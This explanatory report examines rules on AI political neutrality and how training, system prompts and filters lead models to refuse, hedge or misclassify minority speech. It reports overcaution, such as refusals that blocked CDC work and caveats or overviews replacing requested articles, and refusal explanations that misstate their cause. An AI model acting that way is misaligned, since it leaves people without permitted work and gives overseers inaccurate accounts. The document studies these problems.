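The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed much stricter terms in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) again named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma. It also omitted the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see. The draft's literal wording left it unclear whether a model could write a partisan speech for an official who asked for one.

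The March draft also prohibited AI systems from refusing government requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This would have helped a federal employee who needed an essay on an unpopular opinion, but not members of the public. The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models. The law firm Baker Botts concluded that the ban targeted system prompts, filters and restrictions on use. A vendor that removed every filter might therefore still have sold a model whose training made it refuse.

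Under the same draft, the government could test models at any time with its own benchmarks, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and did not have to disclose those benchmarks. The software trade group BSA asked the government to use widely available evaluation methods instead. A vendor that cannot see the test has to guess what officials will consider ideological, so its safest option is to leave out anything unfamiliar.

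GSA published a new draft on 17 June. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted that the draft dropped both the ban on refusals and the mention of DEI. It was stricter in one respect, requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance with the principles rather than merely make commercial efforts to comply. It also listed ways a contractor might embed partisan judgments, including "training data selection, fine-tuning" and system prompts (quoted by the law firm Venable, 2026). The government would have to disclose its benchmarks only when it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor.

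The final version relaxed the requirements further by dropping the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government kept its right to test for unsolicited ideological content, and it can now suspend use of a model at any time.

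| Document | Names DEI? | Main demand on neutrality | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | Yes | Agencies buy only models developed under both principles | In force |
| Memorandum M-26-04, December 2025 | No | Agencies put the principles in contracts and collect documents | In force; expires in December 2027 unless renewed |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | Commercial efforts to comply; no refusals under discretionary policies | Replaced |
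| GSA draft, June 2026 | No | Contractors must ensure compliance | Replaced |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity | In effect since 19 October |

GSA adopted the final clause as a "class deviation", which lets it apply the new terms before completing the usual rulemaking. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, confirmed in late November that the clause had taken effect. Agencies must still follow the executive order and the memorandum, so they may have to ask vendors for more than the GSA clause requires.

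### Can a neutrality rule name one ideology?

If a later president changed only "DEI" in the order to "traditional family values", agencies would have to avoid models that manipulate responses in favour of dogmas such as traditional family values. Supporters of the present order would probably call that version biased, even though it would also require models to be neutral and nonpartisan.

Part of the order would pass this swap. Its definition of DEI includes "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", such as a false figure for the number of women in Congress, which is a fault whichever side it favors. But the definition also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that presents systemic racism as one explanation of the racial wealth gap is describing an idea that some scholars defend and others reject, so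 the order singles out a viewpoint by treating that idea as a sign of bias.

The rule emphasizes DEI over other ideologies, although the government could reasonably reply that the words "such as" make DEI only an example and that conservative or religious dogmas are equally unacceptable. A vendor that wants federal business now knows which ideology officials will look for first, so it has much less reason to check whether its model slants the other way.

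Removing the name makes the wording neutral but still lets officials decide what counts as ideological. In Will's (2026) *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for content the government dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was less open to political abuse than the drafts but still allowed an official to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

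Uncommon opinions are more likely to be flagged as ideological, because familiar ideas rarely look ideological. Suppose an agency's chatbot explains how countries choose their legislators and mentions that some people would prefer a lottery. A tester might flag that sentence as unsolicited ideological content but pass the rest of the answer, which treats elections as normal. The vendor can avoid the risk of a complaint by leaving out the lottery, and takes on no other risk by doing so.

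### Choosing what to buy

The administration's main answer is that it is a customer. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace, but claims an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. A government department may choose the wording of its own leaflets, and a chatbot on its website is similar. A tax agency has good reason not to want its chatbot to answer a question about a deadline with a lecture on social justice or the evils of taxation.

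This answer is strongest when the condition covers only what the government buys. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that denied certain federal funds for fighting HIV/AIDS to organisations without a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could decide which activities to pay for but could not use the money to control what American organisations said outside the funded programme.

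When the government requires an agency's chatbot to answer neutrally, it is setting terms for a product it is buying. Requirements about how a company develops its model can also affect other customers, because the company may sell them the same model. EFF (2026) and other civil liberties groups raised this concern about the March draft, accusing the administration of using procurement to influence AI companies' "development decisions". A vendor could avoid the problem by giving the government a separate version or a different system prompt. But maintaining two versions costs money, and it may be cheaper to train one model that satisfies the largest buyer.

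The rules therefore do not directly prevent anyone outside government from getting help with a lawful opinion. Their effect on the public depends on whether vendors make the same changes to their ordinary products. Reducing unrequested moral commentary could help people with unusual opinions, but removing unfamiliar perspectives would harm them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, two courts considered the limits of the government's freedom as a customer. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

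The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how much control Anthropic had. The ordinary commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy. In the version for national security customers, a monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the department was only a contractual promise that Anthropic could not enforce technically.

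The department's other complaint concerned actual refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court found no evidence in the record that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. A rule meant for the general public had evidently blocked legitimate work by specialists, and a different configuration solved the problem.

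On 27 August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. The department could choose another vendor, but it could not punish Anthropic by also barring defence contractors from doing any business with the company. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it relied instead on a lack of trust in Anthropic.

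A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a case about a separate designation under another law. On 25 September, the judges voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude from its systems. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered it the defence secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of new technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

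That worry could apply to any provider, since all of them shape their models through training and none can fully predict the results. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing.

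The department's supporters see the issue as one of operational control. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor of critical military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it. This is a serious argument about weapons, where an unexpected refusal could endanger soldiers. It has much less force for a chatbot that drafts letters, because a refusal delays an official by only a few minutes.

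Neither court had to decide whether Claude's output is protected speech or whether a provider must help with every lawful opinion. The speech at issue in California was Anthropic's own criticism of the government. The dispute bears on minority viewpoints mainly because it tests how far the government can pressure a provider to change its rules. Government agencies have also differed in how they deal with Anthropic. In October, GSA expanded a deal that offers federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

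### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

Officials who enforce consumer law can pressure providers that sell nothing to the government. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after chatbots reportedly ranked Trump last when asked to compare five recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might be deceptive under state law and demanded internal records. News reports noted that Microsoft's chatbot had declined to rank the presidents.

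Laws against deception are poorly suited to this complaint, because a ranking of presidents is largely an opinion. Threatening legal action over an unfavourable ranking also raises the problem in *Vullo*. Courts have stopped some such investigations. In May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's investigation of Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised the social media platform X, because the investigation appeared to be retaliation for the group's reporting.

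Consumer law would be better used against false claims of neutrality. If a company advertised a chatbot as politically neutral while secretly instructing it to favour one party, a regulator could act against the company for misleading customers without deciding which opinions are correct. The same standard would apply whichever party the company favoured. It would help supporters of a rare opinion only if the company had promised neutrality on more than left-right politics.

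The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, asked the public in February 2025 to describe cases where technology platforms had restricted users because of their speech. In an order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the commission to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. He singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming it might force models to give false results. A state could answer that preventing discrimination in decisions about jobs or loans is different from dictating a chatbot's opinions.

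In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general from both parties also urged AI companies to curb "sycophantic and delusional" outputs that could harm vulnerable users. Providers have good reason to do this, since some users have come to serious harm after chatbots encouraged false beliefs. But models need to distinguish delusions from rare opinions. Someone who believes that a chatbot is sending them secret messages may need help, but a model should write a competent essay for a user who wants to argue for replacing parliament with a lottery.

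### China's content rules

China regulates what AI models may produce for the public, as well as what the state buys. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. Services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

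A 2024 technical standard set numerical targets for these duties. Developers had to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. In testing, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second target discourages companies from refusing all political questions, but the state's rules still determine which questions belong in each bank.

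The American rules are much narrower than China's. A US company that dislikes the federal terms can give up federal contracts and still sell to everyone else, and it can also challenge the government in court, as Anthropic did. A company in China that rejects the required values cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public there. But officials in both countries have named ideas they do not want models to promote, and a provider that sells in many countries may find it simplest to avoid those ideas everywhere.

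## How training and instructions make a model refuse or hedge

A model can treat an opinion badly even if nobody at the provider dislikes that opinion. Suppose a campaigner in Britain asks a chatbot for a newspaper article arguing that members of the House of Commons should be chosen by lottery instead of elected. The article would be lawful there. The provider has already chosen the text the model learned from, trained it on ratings of its responses and towards written principles, and given it standing instructions. Any of these steps could weaken the article.

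### The text a model learns from

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. That collection probably contains far more about elections than about choosing legislators by lottery, and some of the material on lotteries may treat them as a curiosity of ancient Athens. The model's article for the campaigner might therefore give the best-known arguments for a lottery but no good replies to the objections. This is an inference from how training works.

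Existing measurements concern left-leaning and right-leaning views. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from six datasets that developers had used to train three families of open models. AI classifiers sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Most were neutral, but left-leaning documents were between 1.7 and 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. The researchers also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers to 239 political statements. The correlation averaged 0.88, out of a maximum of 1.

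The study covered only eight issues, and the researchers note that correlation does not prove the training text caused the models' positions. Still, the result suggests how a slant could arise by accident. The three model families were trained on separate collections of text that all leaned left, so the imbalance probably reflects the available text more than any one developer's preferences. An essay on parliamentary lotteries has no clear place on a left-right scale, so the study can't show how models treat such ideas.

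Developers also filter text before training. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four filters, two of which are lists of words. A word list removes a sentence regardless of what it means. The lottery article would probably pass, but an essay in favour of legalising brothels might be removed.

Two students reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. For 54 of the 500, they gave the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason against removal. This is only weak evidence that filters strip political opinions from training text, because the sample deliberately included many disputed cases and the paper's example of a political sentence had passed all four filters. Only the separate classifiers that check a finished model's inputs and outputs flagged that sentence.

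### What raters reward

Next, developers train the model on people's preferences. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of response that people choose.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

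Raters could weaken the campaigner's article without disliking lotteries. They might just think that a responsible article should end with a paragraph in defence of elections. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that training can turn a modest majority of this kind into nearly uniform behaviour. In the simplest case, raters choose between two responses, and a share *p* of them prefers response *y*. The best-scoring model then produces *y* with a probability proportional to

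π_ref(*y*) × *p*^(1/β)

where π_ref(*y*) is the probability before this training and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to the 10th power or higher. If 80% of raters prefer one response, and both responses were equally likely at the start, a model trained with a β of 0.1 will produce the popular one 99.9999% of the time. If only 60% preferred the article with the defence of elections, the model would still include the defence about 98% of the time, because (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ is about 58 to 1.

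Real training is messier than this, and favouring the majority is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that it can cancel out some of the raters' mistakes. They propose a method that could in theory reproduce the raters' actual split, but in practice it worked best at a setting between that and ordinary training, because the responses got worse when they became too varied.

The majority preference among raters can also help someone with a rare opinion. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct responses and 40% prefer caveats. Averaging their ratings produces a direct model, which suits the campaigner but not the people who prefer caveats. The raters in this example are choosing a style, and preferring a less popular style is different from holding a minority viewpoint.

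*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which model behavior also depended on the raters' demographic mix and on how developers handled disagreement among them. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models, all now old, with 60 demographic groups' answers to US opinion surveys. The best-matched groups were largely the same across models. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political ideologies ranked low, but people who gave their party as "Other" ranked fairly high, so belonging to a small group was not always a disadvantage. Fixed-answer surveys also reveal little about opinions their writers didn't think to include.

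Combining ratings can hide how much the raters disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied a dataset of social media posts in which three people judged whether each post was hateful or merely offensive. Its results suggest that training on the majority's verdict makes a classifier too confident about disputed posts. The paper hypothesizes that reward models might have the same problem.

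Developers also use AI models as raters. Studies cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that AI raters give higher scores to text they can easily predict, and that people also rate familiar text higher. An argument for a parliamentary lottery is less familiar than an argument for elections, so it might score lower even if the rater doesn't favour either system. But very improbable text is often badly written, so some of this tendency is reasonable.

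### How Anthropic's written traits could restrict advocacy

Providers can also reward a model for following written principles. In its "character training", Anthropic rewards Claude for responses that more closely match a list of traits written in the first person. It has trained models on traits concerning politics since early 2024. Anthropic also uses its current constitution to create training examples and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The company acknowledges that Claude may still fall short of the constitution's ideals.

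Suppose that during training the model writes two drafts of the campaigner's article, and a person or a model scores them on the trait of avoiding rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". One draft opens with a scandal over party donations and builds to a demand for change. The other lists three arguments for a lottery and three objections. The forceful draft is more likely to change a reader's mind, so the scorer may prefer the list.

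A forceful article in favour of elections could lose to a list in the same way. After many such comparisons, the model might write weak advocacy for every side. That would treat both sides alike but hurt the lottery more, because the lottery has no chance unless somebody persuades the public. This is an inference from the trait's wording, and Anthropic's account gives no results for the trait on its own.

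Other wording could favour existing institutions more directly, though this is also an inference. The same trait rules out rhetoric that could "sow division", and a call to abolish elections may look more divisive than a defence of them. Under another trait, Claude should respect "traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive viewpoints in conversations about social change. A model might therefore add praise of elections to the lottery article, but it would have no similar reason to praise lotteries in an article defending elections.

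The trait against sounding conservative or liberal assumes a two-sided scale, and the lottery is on neither side. The model would earn the same reward for mocking the idea as for treating it seriously, so the trait neither forbids nor encourages fairness to the lottery. This is also an inference, and Anthropic's promise of the best case for most viewpoints does encourage such fairness.

In Anthropic's November 2025 test, which mostly concerned US politics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the requests, so the traits have not made Claude refuse political requests wholesale. If the traits restrict advocacy, they probably do so mainly by softening what Claude writes.

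### Instructions the user doesn't see

The system prompt doesn't change the trained model, but the model usually follows it. Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to restate the political behaviours it wants, and reports that this isn't foolproof but can make a substantial difference.

An instruction that works well for one task can make a model do another badly. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 about a dispute over export controls, which tells Claude to treat the controls like any other current political topic and give "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions". This is a good instruction for answering a question. But the campaigner wants a one-sided article against elections to publish under their own name, and a model that applies the instruction too broadly might add the opposing case. This could happen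 even if the person who wrote the instruction never considered requested articles.

A model can be cautious about harm without refusing many requests. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, it found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harm, and that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. The tests were not specifically about unpopular opinions.

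Some instructions are public. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the core prompt for its apps as of 1 September. However, Willison reports that Claude also receives text for particular features, such as rules for ending a conversation, which is missing from the published version. Readers who find nothing about politics in the core prompt therefore can't rule out a relevant instruction elsewhere.

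### OpenAI's move to safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to either comply with a request or refuse it, based largely on the intent its wording suggested. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the weakness of this approach with a request for technical details about igniting fireworks, which could come from a display organiser or a bomb-maker. A model that can only comply or refuse must either risk helping a bomb-maker or risk turning away a display organiser.

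With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began training models to focus on whether the response is safe. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that the model learns to answer fully, give limited and general help, or refuse with a brief reason and some alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift among researchers from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

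During training, each response receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

The safety score depends on OpenAI's written policy for the type of request, such as hate speech. A response can be helpful by doing the task or by offering a useful alternative.

No obvious safety policy covers the lottery article, so a full version should receive a safety score of 1 and the highest reward. The method matters more for opinions close to a prohibited category. Suppose someone in Britain asks for a leaflet arguing that a religion's teachings harm children and that the state should close its schools. The leaflet attacks a doctrine and proposes a policy, but a scorer might see it as borderline hate speech. With invented scores, the possible responses could compare like this:

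| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful leaflet | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Overview of the debate on religious schools | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with a reason | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

Training would favour the overview. If the scorer had given the leaflet a safety score of 0.7, the leaflet's reward would have been 0.63 and training would have favoured it instead. A small error in scoring an unfamiliar opinion could therefore change what the model learns to write, even if the scorer is not biased against that opinion.

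An overview is more useful to the user than a bare refusal because it contains facts and arguments. It might satisfy a reader who wanted to understand the debate, but the speaker who wanted a leaflet still doesn't have one and may not realise that the model could have written it.

OpenAI's evaluation would count the overview as an improvement, because its four-point helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a response that partly does the task or offers a suitable alternative 3. GPT-5 did better on this scale and in safety than o3, an older model that OpenAI had trained with refusals. Human reviewers also found GPT-5's response more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

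These results provide little evidence about how GPT-5 handles unpopular opinions. The roughly 9,000 test requests came from ChatGPT users and included hate speech, but more than half concerned illicit activities. The human reviewers saw only requests about illicit activities. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether GPT-5 wrote equally strong arguments for common and rare views.

### Warnings in place of refusals

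Models also hedge about lawful material that they are willing to discuss. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (August 2026) measured this with 200 books that people had formally challenged in US schools or libraries and 200 with no recorded challenge, matched by period and genre. The researchers gave six models 17 prompts about each book and collected 40,800 responses.

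Only 30 responses, or 0.07%, were refusals. Warnings were far more common. The researchers searched for cautionary phrases such as "mature content" and found them in these shares of responses:

| Model | Challenged books | Other books | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.9% | 32.6% | 15.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 51.9% | 39.1% | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 30.1% | 11.4 |
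| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 36.3% | 10.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 42.0% | 32.6% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.7% | 29.3% | 8.4 |

Phrases that left the judgment to the user, such as "it depends on", were also about three points more common for challenged books.

Counting only refusals would miss the much larger difference in warnings. There were 27 refusals for the challenged books and three for the others, a difference of 24 responses, while the difference in warnings was roughly 2,300 responses. Counting only refusals would also record the campaigner's request as a success if the model wrote the article but surrounded it with caveats. Some researchers therefore use more categories. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, separate complete refusals from partial ones, in which the model helps but also signals reluctance, for example by stating that it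 doesn't endorse the request.

Challenged books received more warnings than the other books, by 19 points in response to requests for a library catalogue note on why a book had been challenged, 13.5 points when a parent asked about a 14-year-old reader, and only 2.7 points for plot summaries. For requests for the most explicit scenes, the other books received slightly more warnings.

More warnings do not necessarily mean worse treatment. The researchers estimated that about 65% of the challenged books and about 5% of the others contained sexual content, so a parent might reasonably want different answers about them. A keyword search also can't distinguish a model's own warning from an accurate report of other people's objections. This matters most for the catalogue note, where the researchers asked about those objections directly.

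The books are also a poor sample of minority viewpoints. Politics was the main reason for the challenge in only 10% of cases, and religion in 5%. The challenged books include *1984* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose main ideas are not rare. The researchers collected the responses in February 2026 and could not determine whether the warnings came from the training text or from later training.

### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

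If the chatbot refuses to write the lottery article and the campaigner asks why, it might answer that its policies forbid content that undermines democracy. That answer is also generated text, and such a policy may not exist. Training changes the numbers inside a model without recording reasons, so the model cannot look up which ratings or principles made the refusal likely, and there may be no single reason.

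Training can also reward explanations for sounding plausible. OpenAI's helpfulness score gives credit for "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", but according to Yuan and colleagues, the scorer receives only the prompt and the final response. It can therefore assess whether the stated reason is plausible, but has no direct way to check whether that reason produced the refusal.

The fireworks example shows that a model's stated reason for refusing can be incomplete. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical information, one of which sounded more suspicious. The model answered one in full and refused the other. Its written reasoning for the refusal cited a rule against instructions for using weapons, but that rule applied equally to both requests, so the difference in wording must have led the model to refuse only one.

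A model can be more informative about its system prompt, because the prompt is part of its input. Willison learned about the unpublished blocks partly by asking Claude. But a model can misquote its instructions, and knowing what they contain doesn't prove that they caused a particular response.

Changing the request gives better evidence of why a model refuses than asking it to explain. Yadav and colleagues replaced each of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts with a bland question asking whether the model could answer questions about the same topics, then checked whether it still refused. If it does, the topic is probably part of the cause. If it stops refusing, the cause is harder to identify, because the new prompt removes the political claim, the provocative wording and the original task all at once.

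Providers can isolate the effect of training better than outsiders can. To test safe completions, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, so it could attribute differences between them to that training. Anthropic could likewise train Claude with and without the trait about political rhetoric and ask both versions for the lottery article. Outsiders who use a closed model can change only the request and, through an API, the accompanying instructions.

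## How filters treat speech by and about minority groups

The classifiers that filter a chatbot's text also have older uses, such as checking social media posts and newspaper comments. They are meant to stop abuse, much of which targets minority groups, but they often flag harmless speech by and about those groups.

In this section, "minority viewpoints" means what members of minority groups say. None of the audits below tested opinions that few people hold, such as the view that a parliament should be chosen by lottery.

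### From labelled examples to a blocked post

To build a hate classifier, a developer collects thousands of posts and has people label each one as hateful or not. The classifier learns which words and phrases tend to go with each label. It then gives any new post a score, often between 0 and 1, that roughly estimates the chance that a person would label it hateful.

The company using the classifier chooses a threshold and decides what to do with posts that score above it. It might delete them, but *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists milder actions, such as an age limit, a warning label or a temporary hold. Some companies have a human moderator review posts that score close to the threshold. That is harder with a chatbot, because AI platforms display text immediately, with no human moderator involved at that moment (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal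 Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*).

Suppose a filter gives two abusive posts scores of 0.95 and 0.75, and two lawful posts scores of 0.80 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.7 blocks both abusive posts but also one lawful post, which is a false positive. Raising the threshold to 0.9 allows that lawful post but also the abusive post that scored 0.75. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because one lawful post scored higher than one abusive post.

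Hartmann and colleagues measured both kinds of error in five commercial services, using more than five million queries between March and August 2024. One of their four datasets was Civil Comments, a collection of fairly long comments by real people. They used 50,000 of these, half of them hateful:

| Service | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary) | 3.3% | 20.9% |
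| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Google's service missed almost no hate, but it also flagged most of the harmless comments. Amazon's missed less hate than OpenAI's and Microsoft's and flagged fewer harmless comments, so a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. Perspective may have had an advantage, because Jigsaw, which makes it, also published the dataset.

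On a real comment page, far fewer than half the comments are hateful, so most flags can be mistakes even when the classifier is fairly accurate. If 100 of a site's 10,000 comments were hateful, a filter with Perspective's error rates would catch 79 of them and wrongly flag about 327 that were not.

These results are more than two years old, and the companies may have changed their services since. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that Jigsaw is retiring Perspective and that platforms are turning to language models that receive the moderation policy as written instructions.

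### How errors can fall on one group

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose a website receives 9,000 lawful posts in the majority dialect and 1,000 in a minority dialect. If its classifier wrongly flags 2% of the majority-dialect posts (180) and 8% of the minority-dialect posts (80), its overall error rate is 2.6%.

The website could truthfully report that it wrongly blocks only 2.6% of lawful posts, and most of those blocked posts would be in the majority dialect. But speakers of the minority dialect write 10% of the posts and receive about 31% of the wrongful blocks (80 of 260). The difference is larger for people who post often. If each error is independent, someone who writes 20 lawful posts in the minority dialect has an 81% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked, compared with 33% for 20 posts in the majority dialect.

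Raising the threshold might not remove the imbalance. If it halved both error rates, the wrongful blocks would fall to 130, but 40 of them, still about 31%, would affect posts in the minority dialect. The website could instead set a higher threshold only for posts in that dialect, but it would then have to guess the dialect of every post and would miss more of the abuse written in the minority dialect.

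### Why harmless posts get high scores

To find out what causes false positives, two members of Hartmann's team read 928 sentences that the services had wrongly flagged. They used estimates of how much each word had raised the score, and assigned each sentence a cause. Five of the causes bear on speech by or about minority groups:

| Cause | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
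| Neutral sentence that names a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Descriptive statement | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Dialect | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Reply to hate (counterspeech) | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |

Some of the remaining sentences were misclassified for other reasons, such as swearing, while readers were unsure about others or judged them hateful after all. The percentages measure how common each cause was among the errors, not how likely a given way of writing is to be misclassified. Dialect may account for few errors only because few of the sentences were in dialect.

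In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues drew attention to classifiers that flagged text merely for mentioning a group. To test how classifiers reacted to different groups' names, they used templates to generate 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The problem arises because people who write abuse often name their targets, so a classifier trained on such text can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. In HateXplain, a dataset of short posts that Hartmann and colleagues also used, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral group words they examined were labeled as hate.

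The team then replaced the name of a minority with that of the corresponding majority in thousands of sentences, changing nothing else. Words for gay people and other sexual and gender minorities raised the scores on every service. The average increase for "gay" was 0.24, enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. But words for Latino people slightly lowered the score compared with "white" in most samples and services. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

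In an extreme case from another dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the sentences were harmful, so at least 185 harmless ones were flagged.

The type of false alarm also varies by group. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested five moderation services, four of them aimed at generative AI. They found that the services were more likely to flag disability-related text as self-harm or a health matter, and text about religions other than Christianity as violent or hateful.

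In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that hate labels were more strongly associated with features of African American English than with features of what they called White-aligned English. If annotators mistake a friendly expression in an unfamiliar dialect for an insult, a classifier trained on their labels learns to make the same mistake.

Language models can make similar errors. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to text, either by stating it or by using dialect. This changed some of the models' classifications of whether the text was hateful. The share that changed varied by ethnicity and was smaller for larger models.

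**Reclaimed slurs.** Members of a group sometimes use a slur aimed at that group to show pride or friendship. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems, four designed for moderation and four general models, mostly from 2024, on 300 social media posts containing slurs against black people, gay men or women. Members of the affected groups had labelled the posts and, by majority view, classed about 59% as reclaiming the slur.

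WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful and nearly all the hostile uses too, so it barely distinguished between them. Its developers designed it to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. Only two of the systems beat the 59% accuracy that would have come from labeling every post as reclaimed, both after receiving definitions of reclaimed and hostile use. The systems agreed least with the human labels on the slur against black people, where agreement was usually worse than chance.

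Clearer instructions can help, but their effect may be closer to raising the threshold for flagging posts than to improving the filter's understanding of them. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy written in ordinary language and estimates the probability that a text violates it. When the researchers added that reclaimed language was not a violation, the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hostile ones. More reclaimed posts passed, but the risk of missing real abuse also rose.

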